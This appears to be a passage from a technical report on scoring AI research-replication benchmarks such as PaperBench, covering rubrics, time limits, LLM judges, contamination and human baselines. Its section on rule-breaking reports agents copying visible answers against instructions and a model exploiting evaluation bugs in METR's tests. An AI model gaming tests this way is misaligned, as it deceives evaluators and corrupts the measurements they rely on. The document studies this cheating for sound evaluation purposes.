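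Ye and colleagues also had experts rate each task from 1 (a few minutes of a specialist's time) to 9 (several weeks). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22% when every task counted equally and 19% when harder tasks counted for more. These weights reflect effort rather than importance, which makes them easier to check in principle, because someone could time a specialist doing the task. But they would be a poor guide to what matters in a paper whose main result is easy to compute.

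When only results are checked, an agent can be right for the wrong reason. Ye and colleagues removed the published values from the papers, but a model may have memorized them during training. To test for this, they made the agents guess every answer without running code. Between 2% and 8% of the guesses were right, depending on the model, and Ye and colleagues conclude that this is not a concern. I am less sure about o3, which guessed about 8% correctly and scored only 16% when it could run code. In normal runs, however, agents were not forced to guess, and the prompts discouraged it.

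The tests that Kim and colleagues use are even stricter. After restoring the missing functions, the agent runs the paper's experiments, and every result must be within 5% of what the original code produces. There are on average about six such results when one function is missing and almost nine when two are.

This rule helps explain the steep fall in their scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 36.5% chance of restoring one function. If that chance applied independently to each of two functions, the model would restore both 13.3% of the time. It actually did so 9.6% of the time, so much of the drop could come from requiring both functions to be right, and only a small part from the functions being harder to restore together. A rubric would have given credit for restoring one of the two.

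RE-Bench's scoring functions let the agent try an idea, see whether its score improves, and keep or discard the change. This suits a task with a single measurable goal, such as making a program faster. Starace and colleagues argue that no such function could cover everything involved in replicating a paper, which requires completing and connecting many different pieces of work.

### Pass marks, caps and credit for doing better

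Partial credit and pass-or-fail grading can favour different agents. If one agent always earns 80% of the credit on a task, and another earns 100% half the time and 40% the other half, the first has the higher average (80% against 70%) but never completes the task. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, reports both the average credit and the share of attempts that earned full credit. On its multi-turn tasks, with Claude Opus as the judge, Gemini had the higher average (0.571 against 0.566), while Opus had more complete passes. The difference in averages was too small to settle which model was better.

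Pass-or-fail grading may reveal little difference between agents on hard tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, four models earned full credit on between 1.0% and 3.8% of their runs. With partial credit, their scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three.

The same benchmark also limits how far partial credit can make up for failing an important criterion. A task's author can mark a criterion as essential, and a submission that fails it can't score above a cap, for example 60%. Some conditions carry no weight but must hold, such as leaving the project's own tests unchanged. If the main result in the worked example were essential, an agent that got everything else right would score 60% instead of 75%. The cap wouldn't affect the agent that ran nothing, because it scored only 51.4%.

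*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) makes a more general case for graded scores by rescoring existing runs from several benchmarks in different ways. One benchmark, ALE-Bench, consists of 40 programming contests in which the goal is to find the best solution possible. Its official scores separate the top ten models into three groups that differ by more than chance. When Dong and colleagues recorded only whether each run matched the median human contestant, all ten models fell into one group.

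Partial credit for runs below the median didn't help, and the ten models remained tied. The three groups reappeared only when runs could earn extra credit for beating the median, as nearly half of all runs did. Dong and colleagues therefore propose this score for quantities such as speed:

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

G is 1 if the work is valid and 0 if it isn't. J is the agent's result, J_base is the baseline result and J_ref is the result of a strong reference solution. If the reference makes a program twice as fast as the baseline, an agent that also doubles the speed scores 1, and an agent that makes it four times as fast scores 2. The maximum score is 3, so that one very high result can't dominate the average.

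This is weak support for rubrics, even though both kinds of score give more than a pass or a fail. A Replication Score stops at 100%, like the capped score that failed to separate the models on ALE-Bench, and Dong and colleagues note that work graded by rubric has no single quantity to put into their formula. A better comparison is SWE-fficiency, where agents try to speed up existing software and most runs fall short of the expert's solution. Partial credit up to the expert's level separated the seven models there into five groups, more than any other method Dong and colleagues tried. The agents that Starace and colleagues tested also fell well short of their reference, a complete replication, so there was plenty of room for partial credit to tell them apart.

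## Which rubric items a time limit puts out of reach

A time limit may make some rubric items impossible for any agent to pass. If a paper's main experiment takes three days to run and the evaluators allow twelve hours, no agent can pass the items that depend on its result. In PaperBench, the evaluators time the agent's work and the reproduction run separately, so the number of items affected depends on both limits.

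### Two clocks

One time limit applies to the agent's attempt, and another applies to the reproduction run, when the evaluators execute the agent's script afterwards. Starace and colleagues set both limits at 12 hours. Execution and Result Match items depend on the reproduction run, so an experiment the agent completed during its attempt counts towards them only if the script can repeat it.

An agent can therefore submit an experiment that it never had time to run in full. Suppose it has one hour left and the paper's model takes eight hours to train. It can train the model for two minutes, check that nothing crashes, and leave the full run to the script. But the full run may still fail late, for example when the program tries to save its results after eight hours. By then the agent can't fix the bug, so every item that needs those results fails.

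Work saved from the attempt doesn't help much. Under the instructions, the submission can be at most 1 GB and should contain source code without "heavy artifacts". The script must generate any output the agent wants graded. If the agent trained a large model during the attempt, the script has to train it again, so two 12-hour limits don't allow 24 hours of experiments.

In OpenAI's own runs, the time limit on reproduction did not hold the agents back. Their scripts ran for 5.5 minutes on average, less than 1% of the 12 hours allowed, and all of them finished. That doesn't show that the papers' experiments would fit into 12 hours, because a script also finishes quickly if it crashes or leaves out the long experiments. Starace and colleagues warn that future users of PaperBench may have to allow more time.

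The published instructions also tell agents that the script may run for up to seven days, when the actual limit was 12 hours. This made no difference to scripts that took a few minutes, but an agent that believed the instructions and scheduled 30 hours of training would have lost everything after the twelfth hour.

### The highest score the limits allow

The two clocks together set a score ceiling, the highest score that any agent could reach within the limits. PaperBench doesn't report one, but its rules imply one:

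ceiling(T, R) = the largest possible Σ (share of item i)

The sum is over a set of items whose code takes at most T hours to write and test, and whose experiments take at most R hours to run. T is the limit on the attempt and R is the limit on the reproduction run.

In the hypothetical paper, branch A covers the methods, branch B the main experiment and branch C a small follow-up. The hours below are invented.

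| Branch | Hours to write the code | Hours to run the experiment | Score from the code | Score from the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | none | 33.3% | none |
| B | 1 | 9 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| C | 1 | 4 | 5.6% | 11.1% |

If the script runs the experiments one after the other, the ceilings are:

| Attempt limit | Reproduction limit | Best plan | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 6 hours | write A and C, run C | 50.0% |
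| 3 hours | 12 hours | write A and B, run B | 83.3% |
| 4 hours | 6 hours | write everything, run C | 62.5% |
| 4 hours | 12 hours | write everything, run B | 88.9% |
| 4 hours | 13 hours | write everything, run B and C | 100% |

With three hours for the attempt, an agent has time to write the code for only one of the two experiments. If the reproduction run can last 12 hours, the agent should choose the main experiment, which brings its score to 83.3%. If the run can last only six hours, the main experiment can't finish, and an agent that chose it would get 45.8%. It would score four points higher with the follow-up, even though the paper's authors consider the follow-up much less important. PaperBench's instructions advise agents to concentrate on what matters most to the paper, so an agent that followed them under the six-hour limit would choose the main experiment and get the lower score.

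The order of the experiments in the script can matter even more. Suppose the agent has written all the code and the reproduction run can last 12 hours. If the script starts with the main experiment, the agent scores 88.9%. If it starts with the follow-up, the main experiment begins after four hours and would not finish until hour 13, so the agent scores only 62.5%. An agent that expected seven days would have no reason to think about the order.

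The ceiling rises in steps as the time limit increases. With a four-hour attempt, the ceiling is 62.5% if the reproduction run can last either four or eight hours, and 88.9% if it can last nine. An evaluator who tried only four and eight hours would see no gain and might conclude that extra time doesn't help.

These ceilings depend on how fast the agent writes code. An agent that is twice as fast could write all the code in two hours, so a three-hour attempt would be long enough. But the main experiment would still take nine hours, unless the agent found a more efficient way to run it or the evaluators provided a faster GPU. As agents get faster at writing code, the time limit on reproduction and the hardware are likely to matter more.

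PaperBench's rubrics give each item a weight and a type but no estimate of the hours it takes, so they allow only a rough bound on the maximum score an agent could reach within a time limit. Code Development items seem to carry a little more than half of the weight, so an agent that wrote all the code correctly would score above 50% even if the evaluators never ran it. The time limit on reproduction therefore can't explain a score as low as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21.0%. The time limit on the agent's attempt might, since it isn't known whether anyone could write all the code for one of these papers in 12 hours.

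### Making the research fit the limits

Benchmark designers can raise the highest score an agent can reach by allowing more time or by leaving out research that takes too long. Starace and colleagues left out some of this research when they chose their papers. They used GPT-4o to filter the papers from the 2024 conference, then read a random selection of those that remained to catch problems the model had missed.

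Filters excluded papers that need distributed training across several machines, depend on closed models such as GPT-4, or require people to collect or label new data. An agent can't recruit participants overnight, so its highest possible score on a paper in the last group would have been low, however much computing power it had.

A paper could pass the hardware filter and still contain results that nobody could reproduce in 12 hours on the one A10 GPU that PaperBench provides. A single machine can hold eight GPUs, and an experiment can occupy even one of them for weeks. A limit on computing time, like the six hours that Ye and colleagues set for ReplicationBench, addresses this problem more directly.

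OpenAI has also filtered MLE-bench by time. Its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, uses 30 of the benchmark's 75 Kaggle competitions, chosen from those under 50 GB and under 10 hours. In some experiments, OpenAI also raised the agent's time limit from the usual 24 hours to as many as 100.

Designers can also keep a paper and remove parts of it. In PaperBench, an experiment that appears only in a paper's appendix is out of scope, even if the main text refers to it, and the addendum can exclude more. If the designers of the hypothetical rubric ruled the follow-up out of scope, branches A and B would make up 40% and 60% of the score. With three hours for the attempt and 12 for the reproduction run, the ceiling would rise from 83.3% to 100%. An agent that had written A and B and run the main experiment would see the same rise in its score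 for the same work.

PaperBench excludes papers that require training on many machines at once, which is how companies train the largest AI models. Such exclusions are reasonable, because an item that no agent can pass doesn't help to compare agents. But they mean that a score of 100% would only show that an agent can replicate research small enough to be included in the benchmark.

### PaperBench Code-Dev

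PaperBench Code-Dev grades only code, so it removes two of the three item types. The highest possible score then depends only on how much code an agent can write during the attempt. In the worked example, four hours is enough to score 100%, however long the main experiment would take to run.

Code-Dev makes grading cheaper, and it could also make the attempts cheaper. Starace and colleagues expect that attempts could be half as long, since the agent doesn't have to run the experiments. For OpenAI's o1, that would cut the cost of one attempt at each of the 20 papers from $8,000 to $4,000 in total. Grading would cost about $10 per paper instead of $66, so the total including grading would fall from about $9,300 to $4,200.

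However, a code-only score can reverse the ranking of two agents. The hypothetical agent that wrote all the code but never got an experiment to run scores 51.4% on the full rubric and 100% on Code-Dev. The agent that reproduced the main finding scores higher on the full rubric (58.3%) but much lower on Code-Dev, because it left out three of the four methods and the follow-up.

An agent on Code-Dev also has less reason to run its code, so it can leave in mistakes that a run would expose. *Reflective Paper-to-Code Reproduction Enabled by Fine-Grained Verification* (2025) describes a case from a paper on image classifiers. The rubric asked for code that loads features from a trained model, and the generated code called a function named "feature_extractor". The name matched the requirement, but the code should have called "fc". The judge noticed the error in this case. On the full benchmark,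 a test run would probably have exposed it before the agent submitted the code.

With the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, where agents don't have to produce results, and earned 43.3% of the credit for code items on the full benchmark, where they do. Its code was no better on Code-Dev, even though skipping the experiments should leave more time for coding. Perhaps o1 had spent little time on experiments anyway, or perhaps it couldn't turn the extra time into correct code.

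Starace and colleagues also fitted a line that relates o1's scores on the two versions:

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

The fitted line converts a Code-Dev score of 43.4% to a full score of 24.5%, close to the 24.4% that o1 actually got. This is expected, because a fitted line normally passes through the average of its data. The line predicts full scores on individual papers poorly, because the correlation is only 0.48, so differences in Code-Dev scores account for about 23% of the variation in full scores.

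The line also fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet surprisingly well. If its 35.4% on code items is used as a Code-Dev score, the predicted full score is 20.9%, and the actual score was 21.0%. But o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both earned almost nothing for running experiments or matching results. For agents like these, the full score is little more than the code score multiplied by the weight of the code items.

The line can't be right for an agent that gets its experiments to work. It converts a perfect Code-Dev score into a full score of 50%, but an agent that replicated a whole paper would score 100% on both versions. Using the line to convert a 2026 Code-Dev score into a full score assumes that agents are still as bad at running experiments as they were in early 2025.

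### Later versions of the benchmark

Researchers and companies have since reported PaperBench results under different conditions. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) tests the agent AiScientist on the full benchmark. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a smaller set of papers, the "lite" subset of Code-Dev, and stops PaperBench's own scaffolds after an hour because their scores had improved little after that. Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations in the UK government's code repository, has an unfinished adaptation of PaperBench with its own default limits.

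| Source | Papers | Items graded | Limit for one attempt | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues, main runs | 20 | all three types | 12 hours | o3-mini |
| *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* | 20 | all three types | 24 hours | GPT-5.4 |
| Inspect Evals, default settings | 23, including three for development | all three types | 6 hours and 100 messages | the user's choice of OpenAI model |
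| OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex | 10 | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* | lite subset | code only | 1 hour for PaperBench's scaffolds | o3-mini |

*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* describes its setup as the official protocol for the full evaluation, which is fair because PaperBench's rules don't fix the time limit or hardware. But its agent, AiScientist, has twice as long as the agents in OpenAI's runs, and it uses an H20 GPU, which is newer than the A10 and has much more memory. The highest score it could reach may well be higher as a result. A different model also grades its work. If AiScientist scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the comparison wouldn't show how much of the gain came from the agent.

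The default settings in Inspect Evals also lower the score an agent can reach, because they cap a run at 100 messages as well as six hours. An agent that takes 90 seconds per step and uses at least one message per step reaches the message cap within two and a half hours, so most of the six-hour limit has no effect. Users can change both settings, so readers can't tell what limits a model ran under unless the report gives them. The Inspect Evals version of PaperBench also leaves out the time-limit reminders that agents get every five steps in OpenAI's version.

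OpenAI kept only the ten papers that need less than 10 GB of external data each. This filter probably raises the highest score a model can reach within the time limit, because large datasets take longer to download and usually longer to train on. The model also couldn't browse the web, and OpenAI counted a single attempt rather than the best of several.

The choice of papers alone can change an average score substantially. In the published results for o1 with the scaffold that scored 24.4% overall, o1 averages 32.8% on its ten best papers and about 16% on the other ten. The agent and the attempts are the same in both halves. This split is by score, so a filter on data size should have a smaller effect. Still, a gap of several points between a 10-paper score and a 20-paper score could come entirely from the choice of papers.

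### Which recent scores can be compared

The leaderboard site llm-stats.com lists Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 63.5% on PaperBench, about three times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21.0%. Kimi K2.5 is ranked first, but it is the only model listed. The entry doesn't include the papers, item types, time limit or judge used. The 63.5% could be a code-only score, so it doesn't establish that agents have tripled their score since Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

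Scores on Code-Dev have reached about the same level. Wizwand's *Experiment Reproduction on PaperBench Code (dev)*, another leaderboard, lists nine results dated April 2026. They cover three methods for turning papers into code, each combined with several models:

| Model | HiRAS | PaperCoder | AutoReproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 64.1 | 51.1 | not listed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57.4 | 40.8 | 41.5 |
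| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 45.7 | 36.9 | 31.8 |
| o3-mini | not listed | not listed | 48.5 |

Comparisons along a row are the most useful because the model stays the same. HiRAS beats PaperCoder by 9 to 17 points with each of the three models they share. The model matters about as much as the method, since HiRAS loses 18 points when Qwen3-Coder replaces Claude Sonnet. All nine results have the same date, so they may come from a single set of experiments, which would make these comparisons more trustworthy. But a leaderboard is a second-hand source, and this one doesn't give the time limits.

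The order of PaperCoder and AutoReproduce is less clear. With DeepSeek-V3.1, they score almost the same, but with Qwen3-Coder, PaperCoder is five points ahead. The results in *Reflective Paper-to-Code Reproduction Enabled by Fine-Grained Verification* (2025) imply that AutoReproduce was ahead. The paper's own method, which checks generated code against a detailed list of requirements and revises it, beat AutoReproduce by 13.0% and PaperCoder by 17.5%. It's hard to say either method is better without naming the model.

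The 64.1 for HiRAS can also be compared with o1's 43.4% from early 2025, since both scores cover only code. The 21-point gap suggests that agents have become better at writing research code. It is weaker evidence than the comparisons within the leaderboard, because the model and the method both changed, and the papers, time limit and judge may have changed too. The gap also doesn't show whether the newer agents can get their experiments to run.

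OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher than GPT-5.2-Thinking and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and set a new high among OpenAI's models. The comparison is sound if all three models worked under the same conditions, but outsiders can't compare the score directly with results from the full benchmark.

The missing conditions matter more here than in an academic comparison because OpenAI uses the result in a safety assessment. PaperBench is one of four evaluations in the card's section on AI self-improvement. OpenAI concludes from them that GPT-5.2-Codex falls short of its "High" threshold, defined as the ability of a strong mid-career research engineer. The card doesn't say how much weight PaperBench carried in that decision, how long the agent had for each paper, or what score an excellent engineer could have reached in the same time. Without that engineer's score, readers can't tell how many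 of the points the agent missed could have been earned in the time allowed.

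## How reliable the grading is

Even when two agents work on the same papers under the same limits, their PaperBench scores are only as reliable as the judge's marks.

Expert graders would be expensive as well as slow. Starace and colleagues assumed an expert would spend 12 hours on each submission at $100 an hour, or $1,200 in total, although grading had taken tens of hours in their early tests. At that price, grading three attempts by one agent at all 20 papers would cost $72,000, compared with about $4,000 with o3-mini as the judge.

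### How SimpleJudge marks an item

SimpleJudge is a program that grades a submission by sending a language model a separate request for every rubric item. The request contains the paper, clarifications from its authors, the requirement, some earlier requirements from the rubric, and files from the submission. If the submission is too long for the model to process at once, the model first ranks the files by relevance to the requirement, and the program includes only the top ten. The model then describes what a submission that met the requirement should contain, and gives a score with reasons. A second model, GPT-4o, converts this answer into a 0 or a 1.

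SimpleJudge can miss evidence that a submission meets a rubric item. If the relevant code is in the eleventh file, the judge doesn't read it and may fail the item. For Result Match items, the program selects text files that are likely to contain tables, so an agent may get no credit for a result it presents only as an image. SimpleJudge also reads the code without running it itself.

### Testing the judge

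Starace and colleagues built a test called JudgeEval to measure the judge's accuracy. They graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the judge's marks with their own. Their main measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items the judge passed that deserved to pass) and recall (the share of items deserving to pass that the judge passed). A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.49 on this test.

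| Judge model | All items | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

Using o1 would have cost over 12 times as much as o3-mini for a gain of 0.01, so Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini.

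The judge, o3-mini, is least reliable on code items, probably because wrong code can look right, while a number in a table is easy to compare with the paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned nearly all of its 21.0% on code items, so its score depends on the grades that o3-mini most often gets wrong.

JudgeEval is also a small test. Its replications were written from scratch or adapted from the original authors' code, and agents may make different kinds of mistakes. It treats the human marks as correct, so it can't show how often two experts would disagree.

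### How errors change a score

Judge errors don't move every score by the same amount. If errors are equally likely on heavy and light items, the expected score is

measured score = a × s + b × (1 − s)

where s is the true score, a is the chance that the judge passes an item that deserves to pass, and b is the chance that it passes an item that deserves to fail.

On JudgeEval, o3-mini graded 83% of items correctly. The second column below assumes it fails good work and passes bad work at the same rate (a = 0.83, b = 0.17). The third assumes a stricter judge that rarely passes bad work but fails a fifth of good work (a = 0.80, b = 0.03).

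| True score | Equal errors | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 41.5% |
| 90% | 76.4% | 72.3% |

If a grader is equally likely to misjudge passing and failing work, its errors raise the score of an agent whose true score is 10%, because that agent has nine times as much failing work as passing work. The same error rate lowers the score of an agent whose true score is 90%, because most of the work it can misjudge is passing work.

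PaperBench's results rule out the second column for weak submissions. A judge that passed 17% of bad work would give an average of at least 17%, but SimpleJudge gave o3-mini's attempts an average of 2.6%, so it must have wrongly passed very little of that work. It may wrongly pass more when the code is longer and more plausible. But if the real judge is closer to the strict one, the low scores of 2025 are roughly right, and the judge would underrate a very good agent, giving even a perfect replication only 80%.

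In both columns the order of the agents stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink. A judge could reverse the order of two agents if their scores were close, or if it graded one of them more leniently, for example because it gives higher scores to text that resembles its own.

### Newer judges

The best LLM judges of 2026 grade clearly worded items almost as well as trained people. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 rubric items, some about research reports and others about the records of coding agents at work. Two groups of people independently marked every item and agreed on 90.4%. The researchers rechecked the evidence to settle the rest.

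Peng and colleagues measure balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on items that deserve to pass and on items that deserve to fail. The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7%, and the human annotators scored 94.5%. On coding records, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and the humans 90.5%. Cheaper models did much worse on code. For example, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 89.3% on reports but only 70.8% on coding records, so a judge that works well on reports may be a poor choice for a replication.

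These figures probably overstate somewhat how reliable the grading is, because Peng and colleagues removed items that were ambiguous or combined several conditions. Judging a whole replication seems to be harder for both people and models.

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave agents 60 minutes to replicate one figure from a paper. Their judge, a coding agent based on GPT-5.5, had ten minutes to examine the work and could rerun the code. They also asked doctoral students and people with doctorates to rank the same attempts. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If two rankings have no ties, the probability that both put a randomly chosen pair of attempts in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2.

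| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and human | 0.19 | 60% |
| Two humans | 0.30 | 65% |
| Two runs of the judge | 0.66 | 83% |

A coin toss would give 50%. The agreement is low partly because Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which their judge disagreed most with a simpler one. But the judge agreed with itself much more than with the experts, so a judge's consistency doesn't show that it is accurate. The experts' disagreement is a reason to prefer PaperBench's narrow questions, since two people who rank whole attempts differently might still agree on whether the code uses 32 bins.

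### Replacing the judge

Changing the judge often changes every agent's score but leaves their ranking nearly the same. *RubricAtlas* (2026) compares two judges on 989 research reports by ten agents. The first judge passed 56% of the rubric items and the second passed 48%, which lowered the average score by eight points. But only one of the 36 pairs of agents more than one point apart under the first judge changed places under the second, and none of the 28 pairs more than two points apart did.

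*ARE-bench* (2026), which tests agents on research tasks, found that judges based on DeepSeek and Qwen agreed on 92.8% of pass-or-fail verdicts. Both judges passed more than 80% of the items, so they would have agreed on about 74% by chance. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.717, meaning that the judges achieved about 72% of the possible improvement over chance. The published counts imply that in about nine out of ten disagreements, the Qwen judge passed an item that the DeepSeek judge failed. GPT-6.1-Sol ranked first under both judges, and most changes in rank were between adjacent positions.

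A strict pass mark can magnify a difference between judges. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) regraded 30 of the papers that agents had written for *Into the Unknown*. The second judge passed twice as many papers on research integrity as the official judge did, but ranked the agents, grouped by company, in the same order. The official finding that 114 of 135 papers broke the integrity rules therefore depends heavily on the judge. The matching order is weak evidence that the ranking is stable, because only 30 papers were regraded.

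Changing the judge sometimes changes how agents rank. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports judges with accuracies between 76% and 91%, and the differences between them moved agents by up to 13 places in the ranking. In a small test for *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a benchmark of replication in the social sciences, scores from GPT-4o and GPT-5 had a correlation of only 0.403. A benchmark's designers can't assume that a new judge will produce the same ranking, but they can check by regrading a sample.

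### Rubrics written by models

Starace and colleagues also tried to have models write the rubrics. Models such as o1 summarised papers well but couldn't produce a reliable rubric from start to finish, even with a lot of work on the prompts. Their drafts were also hard to review because the rubrics are complex.

By August 2025, models could find most of the requirements. *Reflective Paper-to-Code Reproduction Enabled by Fine-Grained Verification* describes a system that extracted criteria from PaperBench's 20 papers and recovered 79% of the items in the experts' rubrics. Most of the items it missed depended on figures or information outside a paper's main text. About 40% of its criteria matched nothing in the experts' rubrics, mainly because it included definitions and formulas that the experts left out.

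Such extra criteria aren't always mistakes. In *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing software documentation, generated rubrics covered 90.9% of the criteria that the software's maintainers had written, but only 59.8% of the generated criteria appeared in the maintainers' rubrics. Experts who saw the additional criteria often agreed with them. However, experts had also helped the system by reviewing the writing principles it worked from.

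Results were worse in *RubricBench* (2026), where the best method recovered only 53.8% of the human criteria, and that method also started from general criteria that people had chosen. In one case, the request couldn't be fulfilled in full. The human rubric required answers to state this, but the generated rubric checked for things like particular software libraries. Under the generated rubric, an honest partial answer failed and a misleading one that looked complete passed.

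A criterion can also cover the right subject but lack the information a judge needs to check the answer. According to *FinAutoRubric* (2026), earlier rubric generators for financial research named most of the experts' criteria but left out the correct values, so a judge could check that a report gave a profit margin but not that the margin was right. Longer criteria aren't necessarily more reliable. When a model expanded the expert-written criteria of *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between human and model judges fell by 15–20%, whereas adding a few short examples improved it.

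A stronger judge may not make up for a poor rubric. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that small and large models gave exam answers the same scores when they had a good rubric, but that their scores diverged and became too high without one. Most of the benefit came from the official answer in the rubric, which a judge of research code usually doesn't have.

Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, rather than people, write a rubric for each of their tasks from a short set of instructions. The rubrics covered five broad dimensions, such as whether the experiment tests what the paper describes. The judge agreed with the experts slightly more when it used these rubrics than when it used one general prompt (0.19 against 0.15). A rubric with five dimensions is also much easier to write than one with several hundred items.

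Starace and colleagues' finding still seems to hold for a complete PaperBench rubric, but models can now write a useful first draft. The recall figures also ignore weights. A model could find every requirement in a paper and still give the main experiment too little weight, which can move a score by tens of points.

### Scoring rule-breaking

Evaluators have to decide how to score an agent that gets a correct result by breaking the rules. PaperBench gives it a zero. Of the ten runs that Starace and colleagues disqualified, six were by Gemini 2.0 Flash, three by DeepSeek-R1 and one by GPT-4o. The zeros made little difference, because all three agents averaged 6% or less.

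The reproduction run protects PaperBench against invented results, because a results file left over from the attempt earns no Result Match credit.

A real number in the wrong place is harder to catch. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numerical claims in agents' papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. Checking only whether a number appears somewhere in the files would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. Some may be honest mistakes, but an evaluator who fails the whole paper over a mislabelled number punishes it as severely as an invented one.

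Agents also break rules more when they have the opportunity. When Ye and colleagues left the published values visible in the astrophysics papers, some agents copied them against the instructions and scored at least 15–20% higher. They often did this after failing several times to compute the answer.

Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluators count cheating as failure, 50% if they discard those attempts and 70% if they count them as successes. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the agent couldn't have succeeded honestly on those four attempts. Discarding them assumes that it would have succeeded as often as on the other six, which is doubtful if agents cheat mostly when they are stuck. Counting them as successes gives the agent credit for work it didn't do.

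METR (2026) faced this choice when it estimated the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
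| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. Counting them as successes put the estimate far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure. METR instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

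The same problem could affect any research benchmark whose agents cheat often, and it would not be visible from a single published score. Evaluators can report how many runs they flagged and what the score would be under each way of scoring those runs. Undetected cheating would still count as success in each of these scores. METR also believes that prompt and task wording affects how often a model cheats, so the rate it found may not apply to another benchmark.

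### Contamination

An agent that follows the rules can still have an unfair advantage if its model's training data included the answers, a problem called contamination. The authors' code is online for almost all of PaperBench's papers. Searching the logs can catch an agent that opens this code, but it can't detect whether the model memorized the code during training.

In 2025, Starace and colleagues thought training on the papers' original code was unlikely to have affected the models they tested, because the papers were so recent. The papers date from 2024, so this reason is much weaker for models trained in 2026. Memorized code wouldn't be enough for a perfect score, because it often covers only part of the paper and has no reproduction script, but it could help with the rubric items that grade code.

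*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that models do memorise tests. In its tests of 20 benchmarks, some base models (models that have had only their initial training) could reproduce complete questions along with the reference answers. Giving no credit for the leaked examples lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. These results don't establish that any model has memorised solutions to PaperBench, but the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that reproduction benchmarks are especially exposed because their answers come from published papers. An agent with internet access may also find an answer during the attempt, even if the answer wasn't in its model's training data.

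The effect of memory on agents' scores is hard to separate from other causes. Falck and colleagues tested agents on papers from 1990 to 2026 and found that every agent scored lower on newer ones. They suggest two explanations. Models may know older papers better because more has been written about them, and newer papers tend to need more computing power, which makes them harder to scale down to a 60-minute attempt.

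Ye and colleagues tested for contamination by having agents guess the answers without running code. This test can miss some contamination, and they caution that it doesn't give a strict upper limit. A model might fail to reproduce the final number but still have memorized enough of the method to write the code quickly. OpenAI keeps a private set of papers for PaperBench, which allows a more direct test. If a model does much better on the public papers than on private ones of similar difficulty, it has probably seen some of the solutions. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that memorization explains part of the 21-point rise on PaperBench Code-Dev since early 2025.

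## Agents and human experts given the same time

Even a perfectly graded score is hard to interpret without a comparison. An agent that scores 21% in twelve hours is far short of a complete replication, but a human expert might do no better in the same time. Evaluators can establish a human baseline by giving people the same tasks under similar conditions and scoring their work.

RE-Bench, the set of seven research-engineering problems, gave one of the first clear results in 2024, showing how agents' and people's scores rose with larger budgets. Agents did better on small budgets and people did better on large ones, as METR (2026) summarizes in a note on comparing the two by cost. Starace and colleagues found the same pattern on PaperBench in 2025.

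### Several short attempts

Agents can look better on a small budget if the evaluators let them divide it. Suppose an agent and a person each have eight hours. The person works on one solution the whole time. The agent could do the same, or it could make four separate two-hour attempts and keep the best. If each attempt has a 20% chance of finding a good solution, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts finds it is

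1 − (1 − 0.2)^k

With four attempts that comes to 59%. With 32 hours and 16 attempts it is 97%.

A person can't really start a task afresh, because nobody can forget the first attempt. Restarting wouldn't help much anyway if each new attempt began with hours of reading. An agent reads the task in minutes, so it loses little time by starting again, and a fresh start can undo a bad early decision.

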